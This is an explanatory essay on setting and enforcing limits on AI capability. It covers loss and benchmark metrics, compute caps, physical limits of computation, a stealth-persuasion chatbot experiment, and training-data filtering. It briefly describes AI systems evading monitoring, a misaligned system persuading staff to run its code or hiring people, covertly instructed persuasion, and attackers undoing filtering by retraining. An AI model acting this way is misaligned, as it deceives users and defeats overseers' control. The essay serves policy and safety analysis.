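The remaining objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with rewards. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train.

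Loss is an imperfect measure even of prediction. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong (2026)* shows mathematically that the model with the lowest perplexity is not always the most accurate. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right, giving the correct answer a probability of 60% each time, but on the tenth it gives the correct answer only 1%. Its loss is 0.92. The second gets eight right with the same 60% and two wrong, giving the correct answer 40% on those. Its loss is 0.59, although it made more mistakes. Confident errors raise loss sharply, so a model can get a better score by giving less confident answers.

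People who favor loss as the unit can accept most of this. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits in many schemes for pacing AI. A commentator who posts as Tenobrus considers it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Lorica points out that loss has stayed informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and Raschka is struck by how well it still matches models' apparent performance on real tasks.

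Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements", which makes the two companies' positions closer than their exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep tracking loss but also measure the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring capability after all training would capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which loss misses. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan suggests using independent testers and evaluators inside the companies to address gaming, and thinks that scrutiny from regulators might deter it.

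### Companies that split text differently

A common limit also needs a common scale, which loss per token doesn't provide. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss on each token.

Suppose that two models predict a passage of 4,000 characters equally well, so that their losses over the whole passage both add up to 900. One company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250. The losses per token are then

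$$\frac{900}{1000} = 0.90 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{900}{1250} = 0.72.$$

A limit of 0.75 would stop the second company but not the first, though their models are equally good. Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives 0.225 for both. Several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard, and they are right about that.

The choice of text is harder to fix. Each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is more repetitive than other code. As oaoage explains, only the slopes of the curves can therefore be compared, so a figure such as 0.70 means nothing outside OpenAI. An independent body could keep a secret test text and run every company's models on it. This would come close to an inspector using a gauge, but companies would have to hand over models straight from pretraining, which they seldom show to anyone.

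### Measuring what a model can do

It may seem odd to argue about loss when we could test capability directly. The best-known attempt to give capability a natural unit is METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives models many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours is

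$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. If $\beta = 1$, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at 90% of three-hour tasks.

Public models now have horizons of roughly 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to that length on METR's newer and harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a regulator whose estimate of a model's horizon is wrong by a factor of two misjudges the date models reach a limit by less than four months. That is a smaller error than it might seem, but it could still mean stopping too late.

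Hours are easy to understand, and outsiders can run the tests, but it isn't clear what the hours measure. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a 2025 forum post about METR's earlier tests, observes that the short tasks tended to be easy, such as a web search, while the long tasks required specialist knowledge. The result mixes stamina with coding skill and expertise in machine learning. The tasks are also mostly about software, so a regulator couldn't tell from a 40-hour programming horizon whether the model could help somebody make nerve gas.

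Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a once-popular exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and by 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. MMLU therefore can't distinguish strong models from much stronger ones, just as a force gauge can't distinguish between forces beyond its maximum reading.

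One remedy is to join many tests into a single scale. The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, does this with a technique from school examinations. Every test $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, every model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and the expected score is

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. When a test gets too easy, researchers can add harder ones to the same scale, and not every model has to take every test. But the numbers have no natural zero, and they depend on which tests somebody chose to include.

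The index that Kaplan uses to argue against loss is Anthropic's private version of Epoch's. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is still persuasive because the 12-point gap is large compared with the differences between successive Claude models. But a legal limit set at a score of 149 would have the same defect as one set at a loss of 0.70, because only one company could calculate it.

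### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Instead of using one general score, a developer can name the abilities that would be intolerable and test for each. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers do this in their safety frameworks. A typical threshold is the ability to help people with only basic technical training to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, researchers might ask novices to carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and calculate

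$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success without it}).$$

Uplift is the candidate most closely linked to harm. A public health official can make sense of a rise from 5% to 30% in the share of novices who can complete the steps, but not of a loss of 0.70. But uplift is slow and expensive to measure, and it covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

These thresholds only work if the tests are accurate. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role policymakers expected them to play.

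Part of the trouble also affects inability arguments: a test can't prove that a model is unable to do something. Suppose that $E$ is the set of all the ways to get work out of a model, with every possible prompt, tool and round of extra training, and that $s(e)$ is how well the model performs with method $e$. Testers try only some of these methods, a smaller set $E_{\text{tried}}$. The model's capability is its best performance over all of them, so

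$$\max_{e \in E_{\text{tried}}} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in E} s(e).$$

A test result gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but a limit on capability needs an upper bound. When o1 appeared, people learned that a model with the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o could do far more after a different kind of training. No test of GPT-4o as people then used it would have revealed this.

A force gauge also measures only the collision being tested. Robot engineers can use it to find a maximum because they can work out in advance which collisions will be the worst, and because they know the motor's greatest torque. They can run the arm into the gauge at the highest speed its safety system allows and be fairly sure that no operator will find a way to make it push harder. AI testers have no list of worst cases and no known maximum comparable to the motor's torque. They can add a safety margin, for instance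 by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, but nobody knows how wide the margin should be.

### Limiting the research instead of the model

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policies, would limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The group thinks it is a mistake to wait for any model to reach a threshold.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets this idea against the preference of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives the group's main reasons for disagreeing:

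- Researchers go on making discoveries while the company waits at the threshold. Thieves could steal those discoveries and use them even if the company never built a dangerous model.
- Stopping at the last moment is risky even when everyone knows where the danger lies. Westover compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.
- Nobody currently knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgment, under heavy pressure to say yes.
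- A company that slows down now proves that it is serious, whereas a promise to stop later is hard to believe.

A cap on training runs limits $C$ in the formula for effective compute, but $g$, the yearly gain in efficiency, keeps compounding. A cap on research compute has the advantage of acting on $g$ itself, because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce those gains. Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the argument, since frontier models that take fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train depend heavily on research. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development.

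A limit could be set in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, convert different chips into a common measure, and sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. An independent auditor would check the totals. In their example, capabilities research falls from about two thirds of a company's compute to a fifth, and customers get about half. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

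The proposal's weakness is in separating capability work from other work. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes it safer, but admit that they can't give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases. A company could relabel its experiments as safety research or run them on chips that it rents elsewhere. In the fuller version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They believe that with extra auditing the error would be about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports using 15% of its compute for capability work could be using 21%.

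An earlier proposal from the same group avoids some of the sorting. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. That would leave 5% for everything else. Publication would discourage companies from passing off capabilities work as safety research, because their competitors could read it. The government would still use an index of capability tests, such as Epoch's, to decide whether the percentages needed changing.

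The audits may be worth having whichever limit governments choose. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around almost any restriction on AI research, including a waiting period before it uses a new model for research, by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Anthropic has already started to publish this kind of information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents.

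A percentage cap can also loosen over time. If a company triples its stock of chips, 15% of the new total is as much as 45% of the old one. Westover mentions a version that would avoid this by fixing research compute at 10% of what companies spend on all compute at the end of 2026. Even then, each GPU-hour may yield more as AI gets better at designing experiments. A cap on research also slows progress without setting a level at which progress must stop, so it is closer to a speed limit than to a force limit.

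Whether slowing research is worthwhile is also open to dispute. Gan (2026) uses an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* to examine where a company should find extra compute for safety research. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it by at most one more percentage point. If this is right, requiring a minimum amount of compute for safety research would provide most of the benefit, and nobody would need to police so closely what counts as capabilities research. But the 75% is an assumption, and the regulator in the model can delay any capability only up to a deadline, which leaves little room for the long slowdown that the AI Futures Project has in mind.

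## Does cognitive capability have a ceiling?

Choosing a numerical limit would matter less if AI capability were going to level off by itself at an acceptable level. An obvious objection to the robot analogy is that it won't, because intelligence has no upper limit, whereas a robot arm can only get so strong.

The half about robots is wrong, because robot strength has no natural ceiling anywhere near what a body can survive. In the German Aerospace Center's simulations, a 2,350 kg industrial robot squeezed a trapped upper jaw with about 36 times the force that breaks it, and robots like it have killed people. Force limits work because designers choose to build weak or slow machines, and because researchers have measured roughly how much force people can take. A ceiling on intelligence would make AI safe only if it happened to be below the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

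### How far away the physical limits are

Computation does have physical limits. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat,

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so if it worked right at Landauer's limit it could erase about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second.

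The brain probably does far less than that. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the computation required, one of which uses Landauer's limit as an upper bound. Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%. These estimates are rough, and neuroscientists disagree about them. A single H100 chip already performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so on the central estimate it matches the brain in raw speed.

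Landauer's limit is not a firm ceiling either, because it applies only to operations that lose information. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes Charles Bennett's 1973 result that a computer can do any calculation with reversible operations alone, which need not release the heat that Landauer's limit requires.

Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, derived a limit that covers reversible computers too. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system with average energy $E$ to change into a state that we can tell apart from the old one, and every logical operation requires such a change. That gives

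$$\Delta t \ge \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{operations per second} \le \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar},$$

where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant. The most energy that a kilogram of matter can supply is $mc^2$, or $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, so a one-kilogram computer can perform at most $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then gets a smaller share of the energy.

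*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* finds that gravity makes the limit stricter, by a factor of a thousand for computers that work in parallel and a billion for those that work one step at a time. Here are the figures together:

| Computer | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain, Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ |
| Human brain, high estimate | 10²¹ |
| One kilogram, bits stored in atomic nuclei, one step at a time | 10³⁹ |
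| One kilogram, gravity included, one step at a time | about 5 × 10⁴¹ |
| One kilogram, gravity included, in parallel | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
| One kilogram, Lloyd's limit | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

The lowest of the physical limits is still $10^{24}$ times the central estimate for the brain. Lloyd warns that engineers may never get close to any of these limits, and it is hard to see how a laptop could turn its whole mass into usable energy. But a ceiling that high doesn't protect anyone, just as the breaking strength of steel doesn't protect people from a robot arm.

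Even a ceiling at the level of the human brain would provide little reassurance, because the first nuclear weapons were designed by physicists whose brains each used about 20 watts.

### Why AI may not stop at human level

Physical limits allow cognitive capability above human level, but AI could still stall near that level for some other reason. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay by Rob Bensinger, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI won't stall there.

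Their best-known example is the board game Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games and passed every human player in three days. The programs' improvement barely slowed as they neared the level of the best humans, whereas we would expect it to slow if human skill were close to some natural limit.

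According to the essay, transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and computers can have much larger working memories. People can redesign a program quickly, and a program that is good at AI research could help redesign itself. Evolution faced tighter constraints. A bigger brain needs a wider birth canal, which beyond some point makes it harder to walk upright, whereas people can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

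Go is weaker evidence than it looks because its rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can play against itself as many times as needed. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games. It did so in three days, and nobody can run elections or clinical trials at that rate. The point about the birth canal applies more widely, because it suggests that human intelligence stopped where it did for reasons largely unrelated to the limits of thinking. That makes AI unlikely to stall at exactly our level, but we can't infer from it how much further AI can go in each field or how useful the extra ability would be.

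Mathematics has since provided a test outside games. Paul Erdős conjectured that, among $n$ points on a flat sheet, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than $n$. For decades, mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid. In 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many values of $n$. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The improvement in the exponent is small, but it means that experts had mistaken the best result people had found for a ceiling.

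### Where more intelligence may not help

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that people have always extended their abilities with tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who also have AI, not people working unaided. They also think trained people already perform close to the best possible level at some important tasks, because the remaining errors are due to chance.

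*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These two predictions make the paper's view easier to test than most. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the broader claim that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, but the two predictions are worth checking separately.

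The case about forecasting is easiest to see in a chaotic system such as the weather, where small errors grow exponentially. If an error of size $\varepsilon_0$ doubles every $d$ days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\varepsilon_{\max}$, the forecast lasts for

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{\varepsilon_0}$$

days. Suppose that errors double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely then adds less than a week, and measuring them a million times more precisely adds only 40 days. No amount of cleverness gets around the logarithm. A smarter forecaster can use the measurements better but can't recover information that nobody collected.

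Daniel Reeves thinks most things we want to predict are like this. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves recalls a 2010 study of football, baseball and film revenues, in which prediction markets did only slightly better than very simple statistical models. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports are a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep the results uncertain. Alexander compares *Brier scores*, which average the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. Prediction markets beat that score by 0.04 in sports, while professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions.

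Alexander also puts forecasters of different kinds on one scale, based partly on rough arithmetic:

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50% every time | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI model without special preparation | 20 |
| Best specialized AI forecaster | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

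Alexander uses the size of past improvements to guess where AI might level off. AI would score 56 if it beat the best people by as much as prediction markets beat simple models, and about 85 if it beat them by as much as chess programs beat grandmasters. These scores would improve forecasts less than we might expect. For an event that is going to happen and that a prediction market puts at 50%, a forecaster with a score of 56 would on average say 54%, and one with a score of 85 would say 62%.

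On these numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor were still right about forecasting in 2026, but only by a few points, and that may soon change. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander says he met people whose AI forecasters were beating prediction markets. One was also beating the stock market by 25%, which Alexander admits could be luck. Alexander gives 70% odds that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters, while Reeves expects it to become only slightly better.

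The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI chatbots arguing about immigration moved people by 0.203 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.135 for the human alternative. Hackenburg, Hewitt, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI also change what people do, such as whether they sign a petition. Neither result refutes their prediction as worded, since signing a petition isn't obviously against anyone's interests. But if chatbots can have an effect about 50% larger, it is hard to maintain that human persuaders are already near the limit.

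### A ceiling on one task is not a ceiling on ability

Reeves accepts that forecasting has a ceiling but still expects AI to become far better than people at most other things. Reeves compares treating forecasting as the test case to pointing out that AI will never beat us at Candy Land, a children's game that involves no skill. Forecasting does take some skill, but Reeves is right to distinguish it from tasks where AI has more room to surpass people. That distinction matters for whether any ceiling could take the place of an imposed limit.

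Matrix multiplication is the clearest example of a task with a ceiling. Multiplying two *matrices*, or square tables of numbers, with $n$ rows and columns takes about $n^3$ multiplications by the method taught in school. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969 and how others had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't be lower than 2 because the answer has $n^2$ entries, and many researchers expected the limit to be exactly 2.

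In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that a matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Several mathematicians then proved it in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives a concrete method. In November, OpenAI followed with a proof that no method can do better, and formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The November proof is by contradiction. A faster method would let us repeatedly compress networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks were smaller than another theorem allows.

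OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum of $\tfrac{1}{2}n^{9/4}$ multiplications or divisions for $n \times n$ matrices of every size, though the Lean version doesn't cover this exact figure. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion by the school method. By this bound, a system a billion times more intelligent than any person would still need at least 500 million.

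Yet this ceiling hardly limits AI systems. It applies to computing the exact product of any two matrices. A developer who finds the multiplication too slow can approximate the product, use smaller matrices, or buy more chips. Maier adds that the result won't change practical computing, because it concerns how the amount of computation grows for very large matrices rather than how long real programs take.

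General ability includes choosing which task to attempt, so a system that meets a ceiling on one route to a goal can try another. Suppose that there are $k$ independent routes and that chance caps the probability of success on each at $c$, however capable the system is. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-c)^k.$$

With $c = 30\%$ and ten independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. The true figure would usually be lower, because real routes are seldom fully independent and a failed first attempt may put defenders on guard. But an attacker can still be nearly certain of reaching the goal when the chance of success at each task is tightly limited. Limits on predicting elections also don't prevent an attacker from breaking into a power company's network.

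Mathematicians were wrong about both problems. They saw a ceiling on unit distances when improvement was still possible, and they expected improvements in matrix multiplication that a ceiling ruled out. Expert opinion that a field has little left to gain is therefore weak support for a safety plan, unless someone has a proof.

### Harm without a single channel

A missing ceiling would matter less if we knew how much AI capability people can tolerate, since developers could then choose to stay below that level, as robot designers do. This is where the analogy has more serious trouble. A force limit works at the single point where the arm touches a person. An AI system's output causes harm only when somebody or something acts on it, and that can happen in several ways:

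| Channel | What acts on the output | What tolerance depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Computers | The weakest software still in use |
| Persuasion | Readers, voters, employees | Their existing views, and what else they hear |
| Designs, such as for a weapon | A laboratory or workshop | Who has the equipment and skill to build it |
| Instructions | Hired workers or other AI agents | Whether they notice the purpose and refuse |

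An AI system that is blocked from using one channel can substitute another. A system with no internet connection might persuade an employee to run its code. Reeves points out that an AI system without a body could hire people to do physical work, as any business does.

The last column is the bigger obstacle, because nobody has measured those tolerances and it is not clear how anybody could. The volunteers in Mainz could signal when to stop, but we can't measure tolerances by attacking a power grid harder and harder until it fails, or by testing an electorate to the point of injury. The numbers would also keep changing. A company's tolerance for malicious code can rise overnight when it installs a security update, and can fall just as fast when someone discovers a new flaw.

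Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical about superintelligence, offer little help with this. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they write that the social effects of powerful technologies arise from complex interactions with people, and that we can seldom predict them from the technology alone. If they are right, no test of a model alone could establish how much of its capability society can bear.

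### An experiment on persuasion

Persuasion is the channel, of the four, whose effect on people is easiest to measure directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most realistic experiment of this kind so far, to find out what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to push a political view.

They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The participants used the service for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

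- The stealth group had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group had an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also had an ordinary chatbot, but at the end each participant had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

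The researchers measured attitudes with three questions and expressed the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. They also worked out how many people would have changed sides in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month:

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
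| Change in a vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 17 to 25 |

If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 64th, and a shift of 0.034 would move them to the 51st.

The stealth effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 40% still hadn't seen one. Being assigned to the stealth group raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who received one was about

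$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations. That is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. A passing mention seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. Participants also noticed something. The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to go on using it.

The measured effect could be too small because participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and because the researchers didn't train the models to be persuasive, which a determined company could do. It could be too large because the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, paid people to use the chatbot often, and measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward, when it was probably at its strongest. In a side experiment on attitudes to social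 media, an effect of 0.17 had shrunk to 0.10 three weeks later.

The experiment resembles a force gauge in some respects, because it gives a unit, a dose and a measured effect on real people. Earlier studies mostly measured a chatbot's effect on people who had agreed to argue with it, and Velez and colleagues show that this can overstate the effect in everyday use by a factor of ten.

But it doesn't establish how much persuasion is too much. A volunteer pressed by a plunger knows when it hurts, but someone who has been talked into a new opinion may just feel that they have changed their mind. The experiment also found no point at which the effect rises sharply. In the stealth group, the third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, yet their views moved no further.

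The result depends on the model as well as the audience. The Mainz pain thresholds describe people, so an engineer can apply them to any robot. When Velez and colleagues tested their two models in a separate survey, with one open conversation per person, DeepSeek V3.2 shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. A regulator would need new measurements for each new model, and probably for each political issue.

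Unlike bruises, the effects of persuasion add up across people. ISO can protect a workforce by protecting each worker, but a shift too small to matter to any individual might still decide an election. One percentage point of ten million voters is 100,000 people. Velez and colleagues can't rule out that the true stealth effect on votes was zero, though they acknowledge that an effect of this size could matter in a close race. Whether it would matter depends on how close the race is, which can't be determined by testing a chatbot.

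## Can an AI system be built so that it stays limited?

A developer who has chosen a limit still has to build a system that keeps to it. A weak motor limits a robot arm's force no matter who uses the arm or what its software does. AI researchers have looked for equally dependable limits by leaving knowledge out of models, designing systems without goals, and making agents search less hard for the best action. A cruder option is to leave the system as it is and restrict what it can access.

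A limit may have to withstand a misaligned system that works against it, a hostile user, or both. A hostile user has the most power over an *open-weight* model, because anyone can download its *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters) and train it further on whatever they like.

### Leaving knowledge out

Language models learn most of their facts from their training text, so a model that has never seen text about dangerous viruses should know little about them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered in different ways. The first stage of the filter searched each document for terms that another AI model had compiled from papers on risky biology, and about 92% of documents passed without further checks. The stricter version removed all the rest, which made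 up 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialized set used at the end of training. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the smaller set, which reduced the share removed from that set to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing that training took.

The team then asked the models about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. When the models couldn't compare the answer choices, the filtered ones did no better than chance, while their scores in other subjects stayed about the same. Next, the team attacked its own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred.

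Keeping a model ignorant doesn't help if someone supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and showed the models the matching abstract with each question. The filtered models then answered well, and a web search tool could supply the same abstracts. The team points out that a person with such a tool could read the papers without the model's help. That argument is good for a single fact in a single paper, but weaker for a model that can read 500 papers overnight and work out how they fit together. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

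Retraining is also cheap if the attacker already has suitable text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would then take less than $100 of computing. The text may cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset and tests they relied on cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

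Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment shows that a capability removed by filtering training data can be restored for little money when the data is easy to get. They trained models that predict protein sequences and left out all viral proteins, which anyone can find in public databases. Filtering made their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, mainly those of retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but no worse with other proteins. Training it on the missing sequences restored its performance on viral proteins and cost at most $79.

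Filtering seems to have a bigger effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute.

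Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. Once every 50 training steps, they updated the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical text they had filtered out. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring a one-billion-parameter model back to the level of an unfiltered one, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. That is still only about as much text as 17 novels, or roughly 0.01% of the model's training text. It is also far less than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, perhaps because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical papers, and a model can get better at that partly by picking up the papers' style.

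Filters also misclassify text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless. They suggest reserving a small part of the network for the dangerous subject. Text that a classifier marks as dangerous can change only this part, which the developer erases after training. Dangerous text that the classifier misses also tends to be learned there, because that part already handles the subject. In a test on biology articles from Wikipedia, this method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it slowed general learning by 6%.

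All of these methods target knowledge, but much of what people fear from AI is behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviors. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced some unsafe pictures after researchers had filtered all such pictures out of the training data, and later training on only safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe output. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that facts are easier to remove because they are precise and come from few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost anything.

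A developer who keeps the weights private can make a model ignorant of virology, and a user with no papers to paste in won't be able to overcome that ignorance with clever prompts. This limit is less reliable when the system itself is misaligned and has a search tool. It also depends on the model being unable to work out the missing facts for itself, which is risky to assume of systems that have disproved long-standing conjectures in mathematics.

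### Removing knowledge after training

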